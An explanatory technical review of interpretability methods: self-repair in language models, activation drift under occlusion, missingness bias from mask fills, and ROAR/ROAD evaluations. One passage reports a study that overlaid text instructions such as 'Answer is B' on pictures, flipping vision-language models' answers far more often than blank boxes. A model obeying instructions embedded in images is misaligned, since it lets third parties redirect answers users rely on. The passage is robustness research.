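In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual sentences, such as one about the sport an athlete plays. They measured each layer's direct effect, which is how much its output adds to the logit of the model's most likely next word. Then they replaced the layer's output with its output from other prompts and recomputed the later layers. The logit should fall by at least the direct effect, since the later layers also lose some of their input, but for most layers it fell by less.

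The model recovered part of the lost logit for two reasons. In one example, replacing the attention output of layer 18 made the attention in layer 20 contribute more. Some late layers had also been lowering the preferred word's logit, and they lowered it less once the word's support had weakened. At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model was trained without dropout, which earlier researchers had suspected was the cause. McGrath and colleagues named the effect after the Hydra, the monster that grew new heads.

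Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, repeated the test on single attention heads (the parallel units inside an attention layer) and on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the gap between the expected and actual change in the logit when a head is removed. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2 without it, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete and erratic. For the same head, it could be almost absent on one word and larger than the original effect on another.

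Part of it came from layer normalisation, which divides the network's running total by a factor S proportional to the total's size. If removing a head shrinks the total, the factor falls to S′, and everything that remains is scaled up:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect.

With a logit of 10, a lost direct effect of 0.5 and a ratio S/S′ of 1.02, the logit changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31, so rescaling alone restores 0.19 of the lost 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling accounts for perhaps 30% of the self-repair. The effect resembles the attention example, where losing A increased the weight on B.

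More recently, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that nothing takes over, because the later components were already opposing the removed signal. Suppose an early component adds 4 to a logit and a later neuron always subtracts half of whatever the early one adds, for a net 2. Removing the early component lowers the logit by only 2, although its direct effect was 4. The neuron appears to have supplied the missing 2, but it is following the same rule as before and now has nothing to subtract.

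To test whether later units switch on as a backup or constantly oppose the early signal, Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal in steps instead of deleting it. A backup's response should stay flat until the signal gets weak and then rise, while constant opposition should give a straight line. In four language models judging whether statements were true, 68 of 81 downstream units responded reliably to the signal, and 52 of those opposed it. Straight lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the response at two others with a median error of 9% of its range. The researchers chose the units for their links to words for true and false, so the proportions don't describe neurons in general. Outside this task, they tested only a known circuit in GPT-2 Small. They also attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined to rescaling, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate for other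 models.

The dispute affects how to interpret an occlusion score because the two accounts differ on what happens when the network processes the intact picture. In one, a backup contributes nothing until the main source of evidence fails, like the wing in the head-first classifier. In the other, an opposing effect is active in every forward pass, so occlusion understates how much each source of evidence contributed when it was present.

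All of this evidence comes from language models, and the experimenters disabled components inside the network instead of hiding parts of the input. Vision transformers also have attention heads and layer normalisation, so the same mechanisms could operate in them. But hiding a patch changes what every layer receives, including any layer that might compensate. For image classifiers, McGrath and colleagues cite only a related result from 2016. Veit and others removed whole layers from residual networks, a common type of convolutional network, and found that the remaining layers often didn't depend on the missing ones. This shows redundancy inside the network, but showing compensation would also require evidence that the remaining layers contributed more than before.

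### How to measure drift, and what to compare it with

Drift is usually measured by cosine similarity or L2 distance, which treat the activations as vectors. Cosine similarity, a · b / (|a| × |b|), compares the vectors' directions and equals 1 when they are the same. Cosine distance is one minus cosine similarity. L2 distance, |a − b|, is the straight-line distance between the vectors' tips, so it also depends on their lengths. In the attention example, removing A gives a cosine similarity of 0.71 whether or not the remaining weights are scaled up, because scaling changes only the length. But the logit is 6.67 with scaling and 4 without it.

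L2 distances are hard to compare across networks because each network has its own scale. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) pasted text over pictures and measured the change at the same point in two models. The L2 distance was 1,027 in one and 102 in the other, while the cosine similarities were 0.866 and 0.957. Averaging activations can also hide a large change confined to the covered patch, because a change in one of 196 patch tokens moves their average by only 1/196 as much.

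Values of either measure need a comparison to show whether they are large or small. One useful comparison is the distance between unrelated pictures, which Wani and colleagues call control drift. In one of their models, control drift ranged from 0.229 to 0.610 in cosine distance, depending on the question set and how the model had to answer. A drift of 0.23 would therefore be as large as the drift from swapping in a random picture in one setting, but little more than a third as large in another.

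In an occlusion test, any visible change to the pixels will alter some activations, so drift above zero for the wing is uninformative until the experimenter has also measured the drift from hiding an equal area elsewhere with the same fill. If the wing drift clearly exceeds the drift for an equal patch of sky, the activations at least respond more to the wing. Matching the sky patch for contrast would improve the comparison, since covering a vivid marking changes the pixels more than covering pale blue.

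### Boxes and text over a picture

Wani and colleagues tested eight vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words. The models came from three families (Qwen3-VL, LLaVA-OneVision and Gemma-3) and had from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. The questions came from two multiple-choice collections, SEEDBench and MMMU, and from POPE, which asks whether an object is present. The researchers determined each answer by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the listed options. They then shifted, cropped, scaled or rotated each picture, or put something on top of it, and counted how often the answer changed.

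Three of the alterations covered about the same part of the picture. One showed an instruction naming an option the model hadn't chosen, such as "Answer is B", one showed random characters, and one was an empty box. On SEEDBench, the Qwen model with 2 billion parameters changed its answer for 19.2% of the instructions, 6.4% of the random strings and 4.3% of the empty boxes. Most of the instructions' effect therefore came from the model reading them rather than from the part of the picture they hid.

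Those instructions produced the paper's most striking drift figure. In the same Qwen model, they moved the activations by an average cosine distance of 0.177, which is 78% of the distance between unrelated pictures, compared with less than 10% for shifting, scaling or rotating. But Wani and colleagues averaged these activations over the words of the model's free-form answers, so a change in wording changes the average even when the meaning stays the same. They acknowledge this and say they rely more on activations recorded before the answer begins, where the cosine similarity was 0.866 or 0.918, depending on the prompt. However, they give the comparison with unrelated pictures only for activations from the answers.

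Text that a model can read as an instruction is a poor substitute for a hidden patch. The empty box is a much closer one. Wani and colleagues report its drift only for the two Gemma-3 models. The table uses activations from freely worded answers, and all the drifts are average cosine distances.

| Model and questions | Answers changed by an empty box | Drift from an empty box | Drift from an instruction | Distance between unrelated pictures | Box drift as a share of that distance |
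| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3 4B, SEEDBench | 8.4% | 0.020 | 0.042 | 0.229 | 9% |
| Gemma-3 12B, SEEDBench | 14.8% | 0.035 | 0.066 | 0.314 | 11% |
| Gemma-3 4B, MMMU | 5.3% | 0.018 | 0.038 | 0.422 | 4% |
| Gemma-3 12B, MMMU | 6.5% | 0.022 | 0.061 | 0.479 | 5% |

An empty box moved the activations at most about a tenth of the way to those for an unrelated picture. The instructions moved them no more than 21% of the way in these models, so the 78% for the Qwen model is far from typical. The larger model's activations moved further than the smaller one's in every pair, though on MMMU the difference for boxes disappears once we divide by the distance between unrelated pictures.

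#### Drift when the answer stays the same

These averages combine answers that changed with answers that didn't, and the paper doesn't report drift separately for the unchanged ones. The changed answers could account for most of the drift. In the first row of the table, if the 8.4% of answers that changed had moved as far as unrelated pictures do, they would have contributed 0.084 × 0.229 = 0.019 of the measured 0.020. They probably moved less than that, in which case the unchanged answers contributed more than the remaining 0.001, but the averages don't show how much more.

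Another of the paper's measurements, Dirichlet energy, can be split by whether the answer changed. It is the sum of squared distances between the activations of neighbouring patches, so it is low when neighbours are similar. For instructions on SEEDBench, the Qwen model's energy fell by an average of 33.9 across all pictures and 34.3 across those whose answers changed. Since 19.2% of answers changed, the average fall for the rest must have been about 33.8. The spatial pattern inside the network therefore changed about as much when the answer held as when it didn't.

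For empty boxes on MMMU, the same calculation with the smaller Gemma model gives a fall of about 6.0 when the answer stayed the same, compared with 9.5 when it changed. The spread between pictures was more than 20, so many pictures must have shown no fall. We'd also expect any plain box to cause a fall, since it makes neighbouring patches look alike. This is direct evidence that activations can change when the answer doesn't, but it doesn't suggest that the covered area contained anything the model was using.

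A model's confidence can also fall while its answer stays the same. Wani and colleagues count an answer as stable if the same option still ranks first. As they added more noise to pictures, the top option's lead over the next one shrank well before the answer changed. An occlusion test that measures confidence might have detected that decline, and with it some of the instability they call hidden.

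### Changes from layer to layer

Wani and colleagues recorded embeddings from the final layer of each model's language component, where an earlier change may already have faded or spread. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, compared every layer. Like Wani and colleagues, they tested vision-language models with mild alterations, including shifts of a few pixels, slight cropping and rotations of 30 degrees. In their opening example, moving a picture two pixels to the left changed the answer about whether it showed two monarch butterflies.

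For each picture and question, they chose one alteration that changed the answer and one that didn't. At each layer, they measured the L2 distance between the original activations and those for each altered picture, then averaged over hundreds of such sets. Comparing two versions of the same picture rules out the possibility that the pictures with changed answers were simply harder.

At every layer, the alterations that changed the answer moved the activations at least as far, on average, as the ones that didn't. For changes to the picture, the gap between the two groups narrowed in the last layers, which surprised Rosenfeld and colleagues because that is where the two cases have to lead to different answers. For rewordings of the question, the gap narrowed and then widened again towards the end.

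The narrowing is less puzzling if the answer depends on only a few directions in the final state, because the L2 distance counts all directions equally. In the attention example, the output moved by 0.67 in the coordinate that didn't affect the logit and by 0.13 in the one that decided the answer. If the original lead had been small, a shift of 0.13 could have changed the answer while barely changing the total distance. This explanation fits the result, but Rosenfeld and colleagues didn't measure drift along the directions that separate the answers.

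Two features of the design limit what the result means for occlusion. First, the two alterations need not be equally strong, so a rotation that changed the answer might be compared with a four-pixel shift that didn't. Second, the comparison is possible only for pictures where at least one alteration changed the answer, which was 36% of the pictures for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on one set of questions. It leaves out the other 64%, whose answers stayed the same under all 27 visual alterations. Those pictures are the closest match to a goldfinch picture whose label stays the same whatever the tester covers.

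### Hiding the patches a classifier attends to most

The closest of these measurements to an occlusion test uses a masked autoencoder, a vision transformer that first learns to reconstruct pictures from a quarter of their patches and is then trained as a classifier on labeled pictures. In *Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders*, Shrivastava, Rameshan and Agnihotri (2026) hid between 10% and 90% of the patches in pictures from ten ImageNet classes. They started with the patches that received the most attention, as measured by attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights across layers. They then averaged the patch tokens into one list of 768 numbers and compared it with the list for the whole picture.

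The mean cosine similarity was 0.954 with 10% of the patches hidden and 0.856 with 20% hidden. It then changed little, to 0.852 at 50% and 0.836 at 60%, before falling to 0.665 at 90%. The classifier's accuracy remained high with half the patches hidden, fell sharply beyond 60%, and was still 60.8% at 90%. Shrivastava and colleagues conclude that the network doesn't depend only on the patches it attends to most and can build a usable representation from whichever patches remain.

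These averages again mix successes with failures, so they can't show on their own whether the activations change when the prediction holds. The paper gives separate figures only for blur. Under the strongest blur, the similarity was about 0.915 for pictures the network still classified correctly and 0.289 for those it got wrong. With an accuracy of 80.8%, those figures give an average of 0.79, which matches the reported one. The activations had changed little for the correctly classified pictures and a great deal for the misclassified minority.

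The paper reports a similar trend for occlusion but doesn't give the numbers. If the misclassified pictures were at 0.289 there too, the correctly classified ones would have averaged about 0.91 even with 90% of their patches hidden. On that estimate, the prediction held mostly because the representation changed little. The visible patches would have led the network to nearly the same final state, as we would expect if the evidence was redundant, so there would be little drift to detect.

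Shrivastava and colleagues also examined individual attention heads. For each class, they identified features that were consistently active on whole pictures, then counted how many stayed active as patches were hidden. Most remained active until 50% or 60% of the patches were hidden. After that, the count dropped quickly, especially in the deeper layers, at about the point where accuracy fell.

A masked autoencoder is unusual because it is trained to cope with missing patches, so an ordinary classifier may drift further before it fails. The study also doesn't give a typical similarity between unrelated pictures, so we can't say whether 0.836 is close. It doesn't report the drift from hiding the same number of patches at random or from the least-attended areas either, so we can't tell whether the similarity fell because the hidden patches were important or only because there were so many of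 them.

### Does drift show that the hidden patch mattered?

Even with good controls, drift can be just as large for a patch that contributes nothing to the prediction. If background patch C in the attention example had the value (0, 8) instead of (0, 0), the output for the whole picture would be (0.8, 0.8) and the logit would still be 8. Removing C would then give (0.89, 0), whose cosine similarity to the original is 0.71, the same as for removing A in the first version, where A supplied half of the goldfinch evidence. Yet C supplies none of that evidence, and removing it would raise the goldfinch logit to 8.89.

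This problem is unavoidable at the last layer. Only drift along the goldfinch weights can affect the goldfinch logit, and an ordinary occlusion test can measure that effect by recording the logit. Any other drift in the final state might affect other classes or nothing at all. If the final state drifts but the goldfinch logit and the logits of competing classes do not change, the drift is not evidence that the patch supported the label.

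Earlier layers are more informative because later computation can still use what changes there. In the capped-sum classifier, the drop in the sum from 2 to 1 reflects the wing's contribution, and an experimenter could see it just before the cap. But an earlier layer also contains much that never reaches the prediction, such as the texture of the background, and drift alone doesn't distinguish this from information that does. The problem is more serious for Valois and colleagues' method because it scores regions by the final activations. It could highly rank any background patch that the network represents strongly, even if the label doesn't depend on it.

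The contributions in the original forward pass indicate what the model uses more directly than the drift does. In the first version of the attention example, A adds 0.4 × 1 × 10 = 4 to a logit of 8, and C adds nothing. This calculation needs no deletion, so rescaled weights and compensating layers can't distort it. It is exact here because the example has one step and the logit is a plain sum. In a deep network, the same method, like McGrath and colleagues' direct effects, captures only what a component adds directly to the output, not what it contributes through later layers.

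To measure how often occlusion misses patches that a classifier uses, a study would have to hide one patch at a time and record the drop in confidence, the change in the logits and the drift at several layers. Hiding a redundant wing should then barely lower confidence but cause more drift at the middle layers than hiding background patches of the same size and similar contrast. None of the three measurement studies did this. Wani and colleagues covered one region per picture, Shrivastava and colleagues hid patches in large groups, and Rosenfeld and colleagues altered the whole picture or overlaid text near its centre.

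Such a study would produce a list of candidates, which would include both the wing and the background patch C if the network represented both strongly. An experimenter would still have to change the activations, for example by replacing the wing's contribution one layer at a time, to find out which of them the goldfinch logit depends on.

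## Replacement and retraining experiments: separating redundancy from the mask

An occlusion test removes a patch's content and puts a fill in its place, and the classifier responds to both changes. If a black square over the goldfinch's wing cuts the confidence by 0.3, the square itself may have caused part of that drop. Redundancy makes the drop smaller, because the visible head keeps the confidence up. A moderate drop could therefore mean that the wing contributed a moderate amount, or that it contributed a lot but the head made up for its loss and the black square caused the drop.

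The fill can distort a patch's score. Most training sets contain nothing like a photograph with a hole in it, so the model's confidence may fall for reasons unrelated to what was covered. The fill can also look like evidence for some class, as when scattered black squares resemble a crossword. Both effects usually make the score too high. The outline of the hole can make it too low, because a black shape like sunglasses still suggests sunglasses even when every pixel of the object has been removed.

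### Black squares and crossword puzzles

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), Jain, Salman and colleagues use "missingness bias" for errors caused by the filled areas rather than the visible ones. They removed 16-pixel patches from 10,000 ImageNet images in random order, most salient first, or least salient first. For ResNet-50, a convolutional network, they painted the patches black. For ViT-S, a small vision transformer, they dropped the patches' tokens, so no fill was needed.

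ResNet-50 classified a partly hidden image of a flatworm as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were black. ViT-S still predicted "flatworm" or switched to "sea slug". When Jain and colleagues blacked out a random half of every image, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Its predictions changed quickly even when the least salient patches were removed first. With a quarter of the image hidden, most of its new predictions were unrelated to the original ones in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning.

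The bias also affects how patches are ranked by importance. LIME, a widely used explanation method, hides random sets of patches and fits a linear model that predicts the logit from the set of visible patches. Jain and colleagues ran it with eight fill colours. For ResNet-50, the top patches under one colour overlapped with those under another hardly more than randomly chosen patches would.

They then hid the top patches from four rankings: the network's own LIME ranking, one from a copy trained with a different random seed, one from the other architecture, and a random one. On ResNet-50, the predictions changed at about the same rate with all four, so the deletion test did not distinguish the network's own ranking from chance. On ViT-S, the predictions changed fastest with the network's own ranking, as expected.

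Dropping tokens explains only part of the transformer's advantage. ViT-S also did much better than ResNet-50 when Jain and colleagues painted its patches black, though not as well as when they dropped the tokens. Dropping a token also shifts its attention weight to the remaining tokens, as in the four-patch attention example, and this can keep the logit from falling as far. Dropping tokens therefore avoids the damage from a fill but can make redundant evidence look even less important.

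*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) still recommends dropping tokens for this purpose. It shows several masked images that ResNet-50 misclassifies but transformers classify correctly with the tokens dropped. It doesn't report how often this happens.

### Running a convolutional network around the hole

ResNet-50's poor results could mean either that the visible patches contained too little evidence or that the black squares interfered. Jain and colleagues retrained it on pictures with a random half of the patches missing, and its predictions then held until many more patches had been removed. The visible patches must therefore have contained enough information for a network trained on such pictures, though the original weights might still have been unable to use it.

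Balasubramanian and Feizi, in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested the original weights. Their method, layer masking, makes the network process only the visible part of the picture:

1. Before each convolution, fill a narrow band just inside the hole with averages of the neighbouring visible values, so that the filters meet no sharp edge.
2. Run the convolution and work out which outputs depended on any visible value.
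3. Set the other outputs to zero and pass the updated mask to the next layer.
4. At the final averaging step, rescale the result to allow for the missing positions.

The table gives the area under ResNet-50's accuracy curve as 16-pixel patches disappear. Higher values mean that the network coped better.

| Fill | Random order | Most salient first | Least salient first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 0.181 | 0.340 | 0.582 |
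| Grey | 0.240 | 0.374 | 0.621 |
| Layer masking | 0.577 | 0.484 | 0.703 |

With black or grey squares, removing patches at random did more damage than removing the most salient ones first. A tester who judged rankings by how fast performance fell would therefore prefer the random order to the saliency map. Balasubramanian and Feizi explain that scattered squares look like a maze or a crossword, while salient patches tend to cluster into one blob. With layer masking, removing the most salient patches first did more damage, as expected. The same was true of black fill when the hidden pieces followed the contours of the picture instead of a grid (0.395 for random order and 0.124 for most salient first).

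With layer masking, ResNet-50 kept an accuracy above 70% after losing up to half of the image patches at random. In the earlier result, ResNet-50 failed almost completely with half the regions removed. The fill now looks like a better explanation for much of that failure than damage to the sufficient regions. The layer-masking result is also evidence of redundancy that the original weights can use, since a random half of the patches was often enough for the right answer.

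#### Colour and outline

Balasubramanian and Feizi also blacked out whole objects. A prairie grouse was often misclassified as a "black grouse", and a bee-eater as a "kite" or a "vulture". These errors exaggerate the importance of the hidden pixels, because the black fill adds evidence for another class.

For sunglasses and obelisks, by contrast, accuracy fell less than it should have, because the masked area kept the object's shape and the fill was close to the object's usual colour. To isolate the effect of shape, Balasubramanian and Feizi cut each mask into quarters and moved each quarter to the opposite corner, so that the mask hid the same area but no longer outlined the object. They reasoned that a method that ignores outlines should show a large gap in accuracy between the two masks, and layer masking had the largest average gap.

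That gap doesn't measure shape alone, because the rearranged mask uncovers parts of the object. A less disruptive fill helps the network use those parts, which also widens the gap. Average accuracy with the object fully hidden is simpler evidence for the same conclusion. It was lowest under layer masking, so less information about the object was getting through.

### Smaller squares, more edges

Edges probably also explain a recent result from King's College London. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on deliberately biased data, then masked 12.5% of each test picture. They masked either random cells or "task regions", where the classifier's relevance map agrees with that of a second classifier trained on balanced data. These maps don't come from occlusion, so the masking is an independent check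 on them.

They ran the test on 16 × 16 and 56 × 56 grids. The table shows ResNet-50's loss of accuracy in percentage points, with maps averaged over groups of similar pictures.

| Pictures | Task regions, 16 × 16 | Random cells, 16 × 16 | Task regions, 56 × 56 | Random cells, 56 × 56 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Camelyon17 (tissue samples) | 6.2 | 5.9 | 6.0 | 24.2 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 4.0 | 1.5 | 5.1 | 9.5 |
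| ISIC2019 (skin lesions) | 2.5 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 10.6 |
| CelebA (faces) | 10.5 | 2.4 | 10.1 | 5.1 |
| Waterbirds | 26.5 | 8.7 | 26.3 | 7.7 |

On the tissue samples, random masking with the fine grid reduced performance four times as much as masking the task regions, but with the coarse grid the two reduced it about equally. Both grids hid 6,272 pixels. The coarse grid hid them in 32 squares, each 14 pixels wide, and the fine grid in 392 squares, each 4 pixels wide. If none of the squares touch, their combined edge is 1,792 pixels on the coarse grid and 6,272 on the fine one. Small scattered holes should also remove less information, because the surrounding pixels reveal most of what was in them.

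Achara and colleagues suggest that the finer mask makes the pictures less like the training data, and the arithmetic supports this. The loss from masking task regions barely changed between grids, perhaps because high-scoring cells tend to lie side by side and share edges. On the vision transformer they tested, random masking on the fine grid caused a smaller loss than masking task regions for four of the five datasets, which fits Jain and colleagues' finding that transformers are less affected by fills.

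### Removing pixels and retraining

If a fill does damage because the network has never seen it, one remedy is to train a network on filled pictures. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced this test as ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It grades a method for ranking pixels:

1. Train a network and use the method to rank the pixels of every picture in the training and test sets.
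2. Replace the top 10% of pixels in each picture with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training pictures.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures, and average over five training runs.
5. Repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels removed, and compare the results with those for a random ranking.

As with a deletion curve, a ranking scores better the faster accuracy falls. The results for the random ranking show how much difference retraining makes. ResNet-50 scored 76.68% on intact ImageNet images. With a random 90% of the pixels replaced, the original network scored 0.5% and the retrained networks scored 63.53%. Retraining therefore recovered 63 of the 76 points lost, though some of that recovery may come from new strategies that the original network never used.

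The 63.53% result is weak evidence about redundancy between regions, such as whether a classifier can use a bird's head in place of its wing. A random tenth of a 224-pixel-square picture is about 5,000 pixels, as many as in a complete picture 71 pixels square. Those pixels are spread over the whole bird, so the result mainly shows that neighbouring pixels duplicate one another.

#### How the new network can replace lost evidence

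Suppose a classifier recognises goldfinches only by the red face, although every training picture also shows the wing bar. An accurate importance ranking puts the face first. ROAR then removes the face from every picture and trains a new network, which learns to use the wing bar, so accuracy hardly falls. The ranking scores poorly even though it correctly describes the original classifier, because the new network relies on a different feature.

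Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is a different model, and that accuracy may not fall until a whole set of redundant features is removed. They recommend removing pixels in stages and looking for a sudden drop. Such a drop can show that a redundant set exists, but not which of its features the original network used.

Their own demonstration on artificial data illustrates the problem. Each example has 16 features,

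x = a z/10 + d η + ε/10,

and the label depends on whether z is positive. Only the first four entries of a are nonzero, so only four features contain any trace of z. All 16 contain the much stronger shared noise η, in the proportions given by d, and ε is independent noise. Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model and removed the 12 features without z first, which they call the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, it held until those 12 features had gone.

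They conclude that the test without retraining gave the wrong verdict. But the best linear weights for these data are proportional to

a − d × (d · a) / (|d|² + 0.01),

which is generally nonzero for the 12 features as well. The model uses them to estimate the shared noise and subtract it. Removing them harms the original model because it relies on them, while a retrained model can cancel the noise using the features that remain. Both tests are therefore correct, but about different things: the first measures what this model uses, and the second measures what the data still offer to a new one. *GANMEX* (2020) interprets ROAR in the same way, as a measure of how well a method finds the key features of a dataset.

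Unlike ROAR, Jain and colleagues' retraining hid patches at random, so a single retrained network could test every ranking, and no ranking influenced what it learned. After this training, ResNet-50's own LIME ranking did beat the other three. But the retrained network is still a substitute for the original, and training on images with hidden patches probably teaches it to rely on redundant evidence. Its single-patch scores may therefore understate what the original network would lose.

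#### What the mask itself reveals

Retraining also lets the new network learn from the pattern of missing pixels, a weakness that *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out. For example, if the two classes are "object on the left" and "object on the right", a good explanation marks the object, the tester removes it, and the new network learns to predict the class from the position of the hole.

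Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured this leak on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. They trained a network on the masks alone, as black-and-white patterns with no picture content. With masks from one explanation method it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on full pictures. They divide the information that a filled picture x′ gives about the class C into three terms, where M is the mask:

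I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

The first term is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test is meant to measure. The second is the information in the mask. The third offsets the second when the filled picture hides where the mask was. A flat colour hides almost nothing, so the third term is close to zero and offsets almost none of the second.

They therefore designed a fill that is hard to detect. Each missing pixel becomes a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. The weights are 1/6 for each of the four neighbours that share a side and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. Where missing pixels adjoin, a computer solves for them together. The table gives the rank correlations between different tests' orderings of eight explanation methods (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation).

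| Tests compared | Average-colour fill | Neighbour fill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most relevant first and least relevant first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most relevant first and least relevant first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Rong and colleagues dropped retraining because it made little difference with the new fill. The resulting test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), takes less than 1% of ROAR's computing time. Leakage probably doesn't account for the whole improvement in agreement, which was almost as large without retraining, when the network had not learned to use the masks. The blended fill also makes the pictures look more ordinary, which should itself improve agreement.

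Agreement between tests does not prove accuracy, and redundancy can make two sound tests disagree. In the three-patch example, the order A, C, B had the worst deletion area and the best insertion area. Removing the least relevant pixels first is insertion in reverse, so some disagreement between the two removal orders may be genuine. Like prediction difference analysis, the neighbour fill can also restore part of a marking that it was meant to remove.

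Leakage may explain some puzzling ROAR results. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that, for three explanation methods, accuracy on CIFAR-10 did not fall until 70% of the pixels were removed. The retrained networks may have been using information from the masks, since all the masks in Rong and colleagues' leakage test were based on two of these methods, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. It is also possible that the rankings were poor or that the remaining pixels duplicated the missing ones.

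The same paper found that smoothing one method's maps improved their ROAR results, and *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias in favour of blurry maps in both ROAR and ROAD. Blurring a map brings the removed pixels closer together, so fewer visible neighbours remain to reveal the missing content, but it can't add information about the classifier. Redundancy between adjacent pixels can therefore raise the score of a ranking that has not become more accurate.

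*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) applies ROAD to three ImageNet classifiers to limit leakage and reports standard deviations of at most 0.003 over three random seeds. Deviations this small rule out random noise in the fill as an explanation for the results, but they don't rule out a bias towards blurry maps, which would be the same for every seed.

### Telling a mask effect from redundancy

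Occluding one patch at a time with a single fill can't separate the effect of redundancy from the effect of the mask. Suppose the wing adds 2 to the goldfinch logit, the head fully compensates when the wing is hidden, and a black square lowers the logit by 2 on its own. The wing's occlusion score is then 2, the same as its contribution. But the same square over the sky would also score 2, and a fill that didn't itself affect the logit would give both patches a score of zero.

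The first check is to repeat the test with a different fill. If the ranking changes, at least one fill is affecting it, but this doesn't show which ranking is right. If the ranking stays the same, the fills may share a fault. Black and grey squares both made random removal look worse than removing the most salient patches, so the comparison should include a method that works differently, such as layer masking or dropping tokens.

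To detect redundancy, the tester can hide two patches separately and then together. Let Δ be the fall in the goldfinch logit's lead over its closest rival. The excess is

Δ(A and B) − Δ(A) − Δ(B).

| Invented case | Δ, first patch | Δ, second patch | Δ, both | Excess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Redundant head and wing, harmless fill | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Additive head and wing, harmless fill | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
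| Redundant head and wing, each black square costs 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 6 |
| Two patches of sky, black squares that look like a crossword only as a pair | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

If each black square lowers the score by a fixed amount, that amount cancels out, so the excess is the same in the first and third cases. The sky has an excess without any redundancy because the damage from two black squares together need not equal the sum of the damage from each alone. The tester should therefore measure the excess for background pairs of the same size and spacing, and look for head-and-wing pairs with a clearly larger excess. This check is based on the arithmetic of interactions, not on the masking experiments above, which did not hide patches in chosen pairs.

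The calculation has to use logits, because confidence flattens near one. In the earlier saturation example, the two additive patches have an excess of about 0.85 in confidence but none in the logit lead. A ceiling inside the network still produces a positive excess on the logit scale. This is correct, because such a ceiling makes the patches redundant.

Like any test of pairs, this one misses sets of three interchangeable regions. A positive excess also doesn't show that the network used both regions in the intact picture. The capped-sum and head-first classifiers both have an excess of 1 when it is measured on their outputs, although the wing is only an unused backup in the head-first classifier.

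## Tests against known answers: when deletion scores mis-rank regions

To show that a ranking is wrong, a tester needs the correct ranking to compare it with. For the capped-sum classifier, the correct ranking follows from the formula. Nobody has such a formula for a trained network, so researchers have built images, and sometimes whole networks, where they know which regions matter.

### Planted features

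One way to get a known answer is to plant a feature in the training pictures and check that the network learned to use it. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019) describes BAM, a collection of scenes with objects pasted into them. One classifier learned to name the object and another to name the scene. The object classifier was right 91.1% of the time on the combined pictures and 93.1% with the scene removed, but only 9.7% with the object removed, which is no better than guessing. The scene classifier showed the reverse pattern. A sound explanation method should therefore give the object more credit in the first classifier than in the second. BAM doesn't duplicate the object or the scene, so it can't show how redundancy affects a score.

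Planting a feature doesn't guarantee that a network will use it. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on pictures in which they intended two objects to matter, one in the centre and one at the edge. The network reached 100% accuracy on the training pictures using only the object at the edge. A ranking that put the central object last would have been scored as wrong against the design, even though it described the network correctly. Since the edge object was enough for perfect accuracy, the two objects must have carried duplicate evidence in those pictures.

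Zhang and colleagues therefore also set the network's weights by hand. Their main network counts the pixels of several colours and outputs the most common colour. Each coloured pixel adds the same amount to its class's logit, so the correct importance scores are known exactly. Painting a patch in the background colour lowers the logit by the number of matching pixels it covered, whatever else is visible. The occlusion score thus equals the Shapley value, so this network can't show how redundancy distorts the scores. Zhang and colleagues also added a mode in which unfamiliar colours disrupt the count, which makes damage from fills detectable. In this mode, they found ordinary perturbation tests unreliable.

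### Birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) contains 50,500 rendered pictures of 50 artificial bird species. Each species has its own combination of beak, wing, foot, eye and tail designs. To remove the beak, a tester renders the same bird without one, which leaves no hole in the picture. The training set includes birds with missing parts, so the network has seen such pictures before.

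Hesse and colleagues measure each part's importance by removing that part alone and recording how far the logit falls. An explanation scores well if it ranks the parts in the same order. The reference answer is therefore itself an occlusion test, with a nearly ideal fill. They acknowledge that this treats the network as if it processed each part individually, which may not be true.

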